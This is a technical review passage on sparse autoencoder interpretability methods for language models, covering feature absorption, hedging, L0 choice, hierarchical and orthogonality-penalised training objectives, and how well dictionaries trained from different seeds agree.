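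No SAE matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but to miss many cases, and latents in SAEs with a high L0 had the opposite problem.

In a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", does. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

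To find out whether the model uses this component, the researchers set latent 1085 to zero on the token "short". The model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they did the same to any other latent. When they first projected the probe's direction out of latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The small shared component therefore contained the information about the first letter.

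The effect on decoder geometry depends on the size of that component. Most absorbing latents in the study had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. If two latents share only a component of 0.12 along the same direction, their cosine with each other is about 0.014. Using the main latent's direction as the parent, instead of the probe's, raises the estimate to about 0.04. Cosines between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.021, so neither value would stand out for a single pair. First-letter absorption therefore makes the main latent a much worse detector but barely moves the absorbing latents' decoder directions closer together. A tight cluster needs a parent about as strong as its children, and the first-letter experiments don't show how common such parents are.

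The researchers also measured an *absorption rate*. They collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. A token counted as absorbed if one other latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The measure is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the first letter's information to another token.

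These experiments date from 2024. SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, now includes a version of the absorption rate and a score for partial absorption. Other researchers have tried to prevent absorption with nested objectives. Researchers have also studied theoretically when merging a family of concepts is advantageous. In two studies, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs also mix features that are merely correlated.

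### A boundary for whole families

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the sparsity penalty at which one shared direction becomes cheaper than a direction for each child. Their generator has a parent direction *v* and *K* residual directions *r*ᵢ, all perpendicular and of length one. Each child's direction is

uᵢ = v + α rᵢ,

where α sets how far the child departs from the parent. When *k* children are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, or *kv* plus α times the *k* active residuals. The cost is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent.

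1. A dictionary of children uses *k* latents and makes no error, so it costs λ*k*.
2. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent with activation *k*. It misses all the residuals, so it costs α²*k* + λ.
3. The parent is cheaper when λ(*k* − 1) ≥ α²*k*, which gives the boundary

λc = α²k / (k − 1).

With three active children and α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.375. As *k* increases, it falls towards α². With one active child there is no boundary, because both dictionaries use a single latent and only the child's latent gives zero error.

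A dictionary can also combine the parent with some residuals. The paper shows that no such mixture of intermediate size outperforms both pure dictionaries, although a trained SAE may contain both kinds of direction.

In *HiPACE*, "absorption" means that the family collapses into the shared direction and the children's differences are lost. Chanin and colleagues use the word when the parent's direction enters the child's latent, in which case the child survives and reconstruction can remain perfect. The two senses are nearly opposite, since a child that Chanin and colleagues would call absorbed has escaped absorption in the *HiPACE* sense. With α = 1, a child's direction scaled to unit length is (*v* + *r*ᵢ)/√2, which is exactly the absorbed direction of the smallest case.

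If a child never occurs without its parent, the activations are the same whether the model represents the child as a separate feature *c* alongside *p* or as a single direction *p* + *c*. In the second case, the overlap between siblings is inherited from the model. Training SAEs with other settings can't distinguish the two cases, because every SAE would receive the same activations. Inputs with two children of the same parent could distinguish them. Separate features would give *p* + *c*₁ + *c*₂, while single directions, as in the generator in *HiPACE*, would give 2*p* + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

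The formula predicted the crossover to within 15 percent for all 30 simulated combinations of family size and α². This check compares the same two quantities that the formula sets equal, so it confirms little beyond the algebra and the choice of a typical *k*. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, crossed over within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 combinations. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent direction together with residuals.

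To test the theory on a real model, the researchers used published TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words under more general ones. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary matched the family's shared direction than the directions of its members. The theory predicts a negative correlation between this gap and the family's estimated boundary, because a family with a higher boundary should resist collapse.

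| Layer | 50 families used to choose the measure | Unseen families | Randomized siblings, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) | 0.002 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) | 0.002 |

The correlations control for family size. When randomly drawn members of other families replaced the true siblings, none of the 500 draws matched the real correlations. The signal was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

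The researchers had preregistered a different test, which measured how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. The researchers attributed the failure largely to family size and then developed the new measure, with a different version for each layer. They finalized it before scoring the unseen families, so the replication counts as evidence for a regularity in how the dictionary matches families.

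The correlation is weaker evidence that the sparsity penalty caused the regularity, because the researchers varied neither the model nor the sparsity of the SAEs. The estimated boundary and the gap both depend on the model's activations, so families whose members lie close together in the model could produce the correlation by themselves. Repeating the measurement with a random dictionary would show how much of the correlation depends on training the SAE. The randomized siblings also don't match the real ones in word frequency or spelling similarity.

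### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs when both features have a latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines dictionaries that are too narrow to give each feature its own latent. The paper calls the result *hedging*, in which a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose one latent fires whenever *p* is present, and *c* accompanies *p* 20 percent of the time but never occurs alone. If the decoder direction is exactly *p*, the SAE misses *c* completely in those cases, and the average squared error when the latent fires is 0.2. If the latent instead adds *p* + *tc*, the error is

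0.8t² + 0.2(1 − t)²,

which is lowest at *t* = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. The SAE does better by always adding a little of *c* than by ignoring it.

The decoder bias changes this calculation when *c* can occur without *p*. The bias supplies the usual amount of *c* on inputs without *p*, so the latent needs to add only the difference between the two rates:

t = P(c | p) − P(c | not p).

The paper's experiments, with one latent and two perpendicular features, include four cases that follow this rule.

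| Relation | P(c \| p) | P(c \| not p) | Predicted *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| Child needs parent | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive component, about a quarter as large as the main one |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive component, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative component |

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positive correlation. In that case, a latent with some of *c* in its encoder also fires when *c* occurs alone, and this extra activation increases the penalty. When the SAE had a second latent, it recovered both features in the two cases where they were merely correlated.

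Hedging can make the latents for unrelated features overlap. Suppose ten features that are common in legal text have no latents of their own, and two latents for perpendicular features each pick up 0.2 of every one. The cosine between the two decoder directions then rises from 0 to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The latents would cluster because of the context they share, even though the features they track are perpendicular.

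To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents, to control for the extra training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose components that the new latents represent. To test this, they took the difference between the old latents' decoder directions in the two runs and projected it onto the span of the new latents' directions. The *hedging degree* is the size of this projection minus the size of the same difference's projection onto the span of 64 random directions.

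For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tested dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and never reached zero. Very low L0 increased it slightly in BatchTopK SAEs. In a separate case, they added one latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

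The value at large widths is hard to interpret because the random directions are isotropic. Small differences between two training runs probably concentrate where activations vary most, so even without hedging they would project more strongly onto 64 trained directions than onto random ones. Random directions that match the covariance of the activations would be a fairer baseline. The steep rise in narrow dictionaries is better evidence of hedging because it agrees with the synthetic experiments.

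### When L0 is wrong

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature, but the sparsity rule may allow too few of them to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this restriction also makes latents mix correlated features. In their smallest experiment, five perpendicular features were each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with, and the component had the same sign as the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

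Training moves away from the correct solution because an incorrect one has a lower loss. With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Judged by reconstruction at equal sparsity, the true features would therefore have ranked below the trained SAE's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the point for two features and one active latent. In their example, the first feature occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur together on another 40 percent, and the rest are empty. The true dictionary can represent only one feature when both are present, so its average error is 0.4. Turning the first latent partway towards the second feature lowers the error to about 0.15. But the second feature never occurs alone, as in the smallest case, so the dictionary with *p* and (*p*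 + *c*)/√2 reduces the error to zero. When a child feature occurs only with its parent, a tight L0 limit leads to the same absorbed directions as an L1 penalty.

An L0 above the true value also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent. SAEs that started training with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong directions. Two dictionaries with the same final settings can therefore differ in geometry because of earlier training.

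One proposed way to find the right L0 uses the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when the directions share components, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply at low L0, starting from an L0 of about 200 in both models. Probes that used a few latents to detect labelled concepts also worked best near that point. Since each model stayed the same while L0 varied, this is direct evidence that the sparsity setting changes the overlap between decoder directions.

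The estimate of 200 for the correct L0 is less certain. On layer 5 of Gemma, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. On layer 12, it was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. In the first-letter experiments, detection was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, the decoder directions of the many published SAEs with an L0 below 100 contain some mixing of correlated features.

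A low average cosine does not prove that the directions are correct, because random directions also have one. If the model's own features form clusters, choosing the L0 with the least overlap could favour a dictionary that hides those clusters.

### Telling the effects apart

Dictionary size and L0 affect the three kinds of mixing differently.

| | Absorption | Hedging | Mixing from low L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
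| What causes it | The sparsity rule | Reconstruction error, with too few latents | Reconstruction error, with too few active latents |
| Data it needs | A child that nearly always comes with its parent | Correlated features, one without a latent | Correlated features |
| A wider dictionary | Makes it worse | Reduces it | Probably makes it worse at the same L0 |
| A higher L0 | Reduces it | Reduces it slightly | Reduces it until L0 is too high |

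The entry for low L0 in a wider dictionary follows from an experiment with 25 latents and 50 features. The best L0 was 7.6 instead of 11 because the narrow SAE could track only the more frequent features. A wider dictionary needs a higher L0, so an L0 that is acceptable for a narrow dictionary may be too low for a wider one.

Comparing the encoder with the decoder helps separate absorption from hedging. In the smallest case, the absorbing SAE's parent latent must not activate on *p* + *c*, so its encoder row points along *p* − *c* while its decoder direction is *p*. Their cosine is 0.71. Hedging adds the same component to both the encoder and the decoder, which keeps the cosine near 1. By the account in *Feature Hedging*, a high cosine is therefore what hedging predicts, but *HiPACE* treats hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder and wrongly rules it out because the median cosine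 in its SAE was 0.94.

A high cosine doesn't rule out absorption either. If a child is eight times as strong as its parent, the parent's encoder row needs only a −*c*/8 term to keep the parent latent from firing when the child is present. Even after absorption by ten such children, the row's cosine with the decoder direction would be 0.93.

Firing patterns are more informative in that situation, because fully absorbed parent and child latents never fire together even though their decoder directions overlap. An experimenter can therefore find candidates for absorption by searching for pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a positive cosine but which fire together less often than chance. Some of these pairs will be ordinary alternatives, such as two days of the week, so confirming absorption also requires labelled cases of the parent concept and an intervention like the one on "short",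 which shows that the model uses the shared component.

Another quick check on a cluster of decoder directions is to project the suspected parent's direction out of every other member and recompute the cosines. In the smallest case, the cosine between siblings that overlap only through absorption drops from 0.5 to 0. Any overlap that remains needs another explanation, such as hedging towards a shared context or features that are close together in the model itself.

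## Training objectives that build in hierarchy or spacing

Several newer SAE objectives constrain how latents relate to one another, often to prevent absorption. Some require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, some tie each specific latent to a general one, and others push decoder directions apart. Most reduce absorption, but they also encourage the patterns that researchers later look for in the dictionary.

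### The Matryoshka loss

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, numbers its latents and contains several smaller SAEs. Each consists of the first *m* latents and must reconstruct the input without the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all these prefixes:

L = Σₘ ‖x − (z₁v₁ + … + zₘvₘ + b_dec)‖² + α L_aux,

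where L_aux is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. Their main SAEs had 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, while one in the last group contributes only to the full one.

Early latents become general and late ones specific for three reasons:

1. The first 2,048 latents have to cover all the text, so training favours directions that remove a lot of error. A feature perpendicular to the others accounts for its frequency times its average squared strength.
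2. An early latent can't leave some of its cases to a later, more specific latent, because the short prefixes would then lack its contribution there.
3. Later latents receive gradients only from the longer prefixes, where earlier latents have already reconstructed the common part. Mostly specific detail remains.

The smallest case of absorption illustrates the second step. Take a parent feature *p* and an equally strong child *c*, with the parent's latent first, the child's second, and an L1 penalty λ on each prefix. On the input *p* + *c*, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

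| | Separate *p* and *c* | Child's latent absorbs *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost, summed over both prefixes | 3 | 1.41 |

In the plain loss, any positive penalty favours absorption. Here, ignoring the shrinkage that L1 causes, absorption pays only if λ exceeds 0.63.

This protection depends on the parent's latent being in an earlier group than the child's. Within one group, every prefix contains both latents or neither, so the usual pressure to absorb returns. The loss also ranks features by how much error they remove, not by how general they are. If a child accompanies its parent 20 percent of the time but is four times as strong, it accounts for 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 times as much squared error. A one-latent prefix then does best with the absorbed direction *p* + 4*c*, and the parent comes second.

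Short prefixes are also narrow dictionaries, which encourages hedging. Suppose an early latent adds *p* + *tc*, the child occurs in a share *q* of the parent's cases, and *n* longer prefixes include a latent for the child. That latent can add missing *c* but cannot remove an excess, so the total error is lowest at

t = q / (q + (n + 1)(1 − q)).

With *q* = 0.2, this gives 0.2 for a narrow SAE on its own, 0.11 with one longer prefix and 0.05 with four. Nested training can therefore leave a small overlap between parent and child even if the planted features are perpendicular.

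### What nested training changed

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the loss on 20 planted features arranged in a tree, where each child could occur only with its parent. Each SAE had 20 latents in 20 dimensions. In the plain SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, and parent and child latents had high cosine similarity. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted features with only small overlaps, and its parent latents kept firing when their children were present.

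However, the loss was not the only difference between the two SAEs. The paper also lists a controller specific to the Matryoshka version, which steered its L0 towards the true value of 1.23. A wrong L0 can mix correlated features by itself, so some of the improvement may come from the controller.

The results on Gemma-2-2B are more directly comparable, because Bussmann and colleagues trained the Matryoshka and baseline SAEs with the same data order and hyperparameters. At layer 12 with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three, and it explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK.

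The decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs also shared less structure than those of BatchTopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained *meta-SAEs*, which reconstruct one SAE's decoder directions from a smaller dictionary with about four active latents. In the largest dictionaries they compared, the meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42 percent in the Matryoshka ones.

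Varying the strength of the nesting suggests that nesting causes the reduction in absorption. Giving the short prefixes less weight increased absorption, as did using three groups instead of five. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly further but worsened reconstruction and interpretability scores.

Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on Gemma did not carry over to models trained only on chess or Othello, which offer the best labels because the state of the board supplies known features. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other types at finding those features, and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess model's small width, 512 dimensions, may explain the slightly worse results.

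### Order without parents and children

Prefix losses are older than SAEs. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) trained an autoencoder by drawing a random cut-off and dropping every unit after it. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) notes that this fits a principal component analysis when the autoencoder is linear. If the decoder columns are also perpendicular, the units come out in order of decreasing variance. Any anisotropic cloud of points has such an order, even one drawn from a normal distribution with no concepts in it, so an ordered dictionary is not evidence of a concept hierarchy.

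*Ordered SAEs* apply the idea to sparse dictionaries by treating every latent as the end of a prefix. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, minimise the expected error

L = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖x − (z₁v₁ + … + z_ℓ v_ℓ)‖²,

where p(ℓ) is the probability of cutting the dictionary after latent ℓ. They state a theorem that, under conditions that make the sparse solution unique, the minimum recovers the true features in order of frequency. The proof takes this order as given instead of deriving it from the loss. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, one with strength 1 on 40 percent of inputs and the other with strength 3 on 10 percent. The rarer one accounts for 0.9 of the average squared length and the commoner one for 0.4, so the loss puts the rarer one first. The theorem needs a further condition, such as equal average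 strength.

Their synthetic data meet that condition and contain no hierarchy, since no feature requires another to be present. This makes it the closest available test of a prefix loss on flat data. The data have 100 random feature directions in 80 dimensions, with five active per input, and some features are much more frequent than others.

| SAE | Agreement with the frequency order | Average cosine with the planted features |
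|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Agreement is a rank correlation, so 1 would be a perfect match. The ordered SAE sorted its latents from common to rare, although no feature was a parent of any other. The order reflected real differences in frequency, but a reader would have been wrong to take early latents for general concepts and late ones for their special cases.

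The Matryoshka results are harder to interpret. Perfect sorting into five equal groups would give a correlation of about 0.96 even with random order inside each group, so the coarseness of the groups can't explain correlations near zero. Poor recovery of the features is a likelier explanation. The fixed-prefix result also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.67. This test therefore doesn't establish what a well-trained Matryoshka SAE does on flat data.

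Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B with different seeds, placed matching latents in a similar order, with a correlation of almost 0.8. Late latents appear in few prefixes, so they receive little gradient. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for the smaller model Pythia-70M on different datasets from the same initialization, the order agreed almost perfectly, and they suspect this is because the late latents had barely moved. The end of an ordered dictionary may therefore look evenly spread because much of it is still close to its random start.

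HierarchicalTopK nests something else. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains one SAE for every *k* up to a maximum *K*, so that the strongest latent, the strongest two and so on must each reconstruct as well as possible:

L = Σₖ ‖x − x̂ₖ‖², for k = 1, …, K, up to the choice of weights,

where x̂ₖ uses the *k* largest activations on that input. The ranking changes from input to input, so no latent is permanently early or late, and the hierarchy is one of budgets, not concepts.

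In the smallest case, *K* = 2, this objective even adds pressure towards absorption. Separate latents for *p* and *c* together reconstruct *p* + *c* perfectly, but either one alone leaves an error of 1. The absorbed direction (*p* + *c*)/√2 leaves no error with one latent or two. Ordinary TopK with *k* = 2 would give both dictionaries the same loss, whereas the nested budgets give the absorbed one a lower loss.

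### Assigning a parent to each latent

Researchers usually look for parent–child pairs after training by checking whether one latent fires whenever another does. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this *activation coverage* and give two examples of how it fails. One latent fired on 20 percent of tokens and aligned with the first principal component of the activations. It had no interpretable meaning, but it covered almost every rarer latent and so appeared to be their parent. Another latent, for time words such as "weekdays" and "morning", covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it fired weakly on those tokens.

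They therefore add a *reconstruction test*. A linear probe learns to detect the inputs on which the child's latent fires, and the probe's direction *d*\* stands for the child's concept. With v_p and v_c for the two decoder directions, the pair's score is

min(d\*·v_c, d\*·v_p).

Both directions must therefore help build the concept. The time latent scored well with its more specific time latents and badly with the political one.

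A Tree SAE builds in parent-child pairs of latents. It divides its latents into layers and assigns each latent above the first layer to a parent in a lower layer, or to a root that is always on. A child can fire only if its parent does. As in the Matryoshka loss, the first layer must reconstruct the input on its own, as must the first two layers together, and so on. Training also reassigns dead children to parents with a high accumulated loss.

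On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had far more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than TopK or Matryoshka SAEs did, and about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs. In that comparison, a pair met the reconstruction condition if the parent and child were both among the five decoder directions closest to the probe.

The gate guarantees coverage for any assigned pair, however arbitrary, so coverage is not evidence about the model here. The reassignment rule gives more children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly, so the number of children is not evidence about the concept either. The reconstruction test is more informative, but Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that the gate and the layered loss push pairs towards passing it, which would mean that the training procedure produces part of the result.

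Their argument is weaker than they claim. It covers only one concept and assumes that the parent and child directions are nearly perpendicular, which limits the score to about 0.71. Their approximate loss is 0.5 at that score, but it falls to zero when the parent represents the concept without the child, which gives a score of zero. A real parent also has other children, so this calculation doesn't establish what training does in practice.

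In Tree SAE pairs with full coverage, the absolute cosine between parent and child decoder directions averaged 0.044, compared with 0.060 in a TopK SAE and 0.029 for random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The hierarchy exists mainly in which latents fire together, so a nearest-neighbour map of decoder directions would hardly reveal it.

### Pushing directions apart

Orthogonality penalties need no notion of parents or order. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on each latent's closest neighbour:

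L_orth = average over i of (max over j ≠ i of vᵢ·vⱼ)², for directions of length one.

To save computation, the program divides the latents into random chunks at each step and looks for neighbours only within a chunk. The maximum uses signed cosines, so the penalty does not apply to two latents that point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1) to represent one signed quantity.

The table gives their results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70 at layer 20 of each model. The last row gives the value expected for isotropic random directions.

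| SAE | Cosine with nearest neighbour, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Gemma | Explained variance, Gemma | Cosine with nearest neighbour, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.517 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Random directions | 0.09 | – | – | 0.07 | – |

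OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with the extra penalty. On the same Gemma activations, the penalty cut the average nearest-neighbour cosine by two thirds and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. Most of the closeness in the BatchTopK dictionary was therefore unnecessary for reconstruction, and changing the objective removed it without changing the model.

The spread-out dictionary is not necessarily closer to the model's features. If the model places two features at a cosine of 0.4, the penalty will push their latents apart too. These experiments can't show whether this happened, because they use language models, whose true feature angles are unknown. OrtSAE's near-random spacing is also no evidence that the model's features are nearly perpendicular, because the objective encourages that spacing.

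Wider spacing also does not always mean less absorption in these results. OrtSAE has lower cosines than Matryoshka but three to six times as much absorption. One reason is that first-letter absorption raises cosines by only a few hundredths, too little for a penalty on the nearest neighbour to have much effect. OrtSAE must therefore reduce this kind of absorption less directly.

Other designs penalise different kinds of overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of directions. For directions of length one, this directly rewards an even spectrum and closeness to the cross-talk floor. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises a direction if a small second dictionary can reconstruct it from a few shared parts, which targets blends such as (*p* + *c*)/√2 more specifically. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*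 (2025) pushes one top-level latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to another's decoder direction, and trains the top level to reconstruct the input by itself.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) has the SAE select latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next to explain what remains. Each new direction tends to be perpendicular to what the SAE has already explained on that input, while latents that rarely fire together can have similar directions. Cao and colleagues found that this design reconstructed GPT-2's activations best but had more absorption than TopK.

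*Archetypal SAEs*, which Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of data points, so it lies in their convex hull. A relaxed version lets directions lie slightly outside the hull.

The rule ties the dictionary to the data, but it can also make directions overlap. If the inputs are 0, *p* and *p* + *c*, no average of them points along *c* alone. The nearest available direction is *p* + *c*, which has a cosine of 0.71 with *p*, so the strict rule imposes the absorbed geometry. Averaging can also exaggerate a component common to all activations. If each data point is a common vector plus an unrelated remainder of equal length, two points have a cosine of 0.5, but two averages of ten points each, with no points shared, have a cosine of 0.91. Centring the data first removes the common part, but the hull then surrounds the origin,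 so the rule barely restricts directions that are afterwards scaled to length one.

### Revealed or imposed

One argument for these objectives is that sparsity distorts a hierarchy already in the model, and nested training removes the distortion. The first-letter results support this argument because the labels come from spelling, not from the SAE, and interventions show that Gemma uses the letter information that absorption hides. A dictionary that tracks the letter more completely is therefore better evidence about the model in that respect.

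Another possible explanation is that a prefix loss orders latents on any data where some directions account for more variance than others, and that a gate produces parents and children wherever it is used. The link to principal component analysis and the ordered SAE's results on flat data support the claim about ordering, but they don't show that false parent–child pairs would pass a test of meaning.

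Three experiments could separate the readings further:

| Experiment | If the objective reveals a hierarchy | If the objective imposes one |
|---|---|---|
| Data with uneven frequencies but no parents or children | Latents may follow frequency, but few pairs pass the reconstruction test | Many pairs pass |
| A Tree SAE retrained with random, fixed parents | Worse reconstruction, more dead children, fewer pairs that pass | Little change |
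| The same SAE on a model with random weights | Far fewer pairs that pass than in the trained model | A similar number |

Only the ordered SAE's tests on synthetic data come close to the first experiment, and they measured order and recovery, not pairs. Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report a test with shuffled parents or a random model. However, Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE without reassignment, so its latents kept parents chosen before any latent had a meaning. For this comparison they report only dead latents, which made up about 8 percent of the third layer without reassignment and almost none of it with reassignment. If they had also scored the fixed tree's pairs with the reconstruction test, this would have been very nearly the second experiment.

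A random model still receives ordinary text, so the latents of an autoencoder trained on it could be ordered from common to rare under either reading. The number of pairs that pass the reconstruction test is therefore a better measure than this order.

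## Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds

Changing the random seed is the smallest change an experimenter can make to SAE training. The model, the text, the sparsity rule and the objective stay the same, so any difference between the resulting dictionaries comes from chance. In the two main studies of this kind, the seed changes only the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also fixed the random sampling of activations. Dictionaries trained on the text in different orders would probably agree less, so these studies may understate how much dictionaries vary.

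### Pairing the latents

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE has no particular counterpart in another. A comparison therefore starts by pairing latents up, usually by the cosine between their decoder directions. There are two common methods:

- **Best cosine** pairs each latent in dictionary A with the closest latent in dictionary B. Several latents in A can share a partner.
- **One-to-one matching** gives each latent in A its own partner in B, chosen so that the sum of all the cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum exactly.

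Best-cosine and one-to-one matching give different results when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. If A has three near-copies of a direction and B has one, best cosine finds a good match for all three copies, while one-to-one matching finds a good match for only one and leaves the other two with unrelated partners. This seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98 percent, and Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference.

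The next step is usually to count the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, typically 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent, with cosines of at least 0.7. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) counts a latent as consistent only if it has a match in every other run.

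The alternative is to average the cosine over all pairs, without a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does this by pairing latents one-to-one and averaging their absolute cosines. Because the absolute value ignores sign, a latent can match the wrong one of two latents that point in opposite directions.

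### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Scores that count matches above a threshold need a different baseline from scores that average the best cosines. In 768 dimensions, the probability that two isotropic random directions have a cosine above 0.7 is below 10⁻¹¹⁰, so random dictionaries would have no matches at that threshold. Their average best cosine is about 0.14 for 16,384 latents, but much higher in small spaces. Song and colleagues ran one synthetic test with 16 planted features in eight dimensions, where a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features and an SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.61, so the L1 result is close to chance.

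Anisotropy raises both baselines. When one or two coordinates dominate the activations, as in Llama and Qwen, unrelated directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more. In such models, a count of matches above 0.7 should also be compared with the count from a covariance-matched null model.

As evidence that two latents do the same thing, 0.7 is a weak requirement. It corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees. Suppose two latents always fire together, the second *r* times as strongly as the first, and their directions have cosine *c*. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

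1 + r² − 2rc,

which is smallest at *r* = *c*, where it equals 1 − *c*². With *c* = 0.7, this is 0.51, so even a perfectly synchronized partner misses half of the squared contribution.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents from different seeds have similar effects on the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

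Li also fitted cut-offs of 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine to predict which pairs would pass. The encoder matters because two latents can add the same direction on different inputs. When Li shuffled the encoder rows among an SAE's latents, every decoder direction still had a match with a cosine of 1, but no pair passed.

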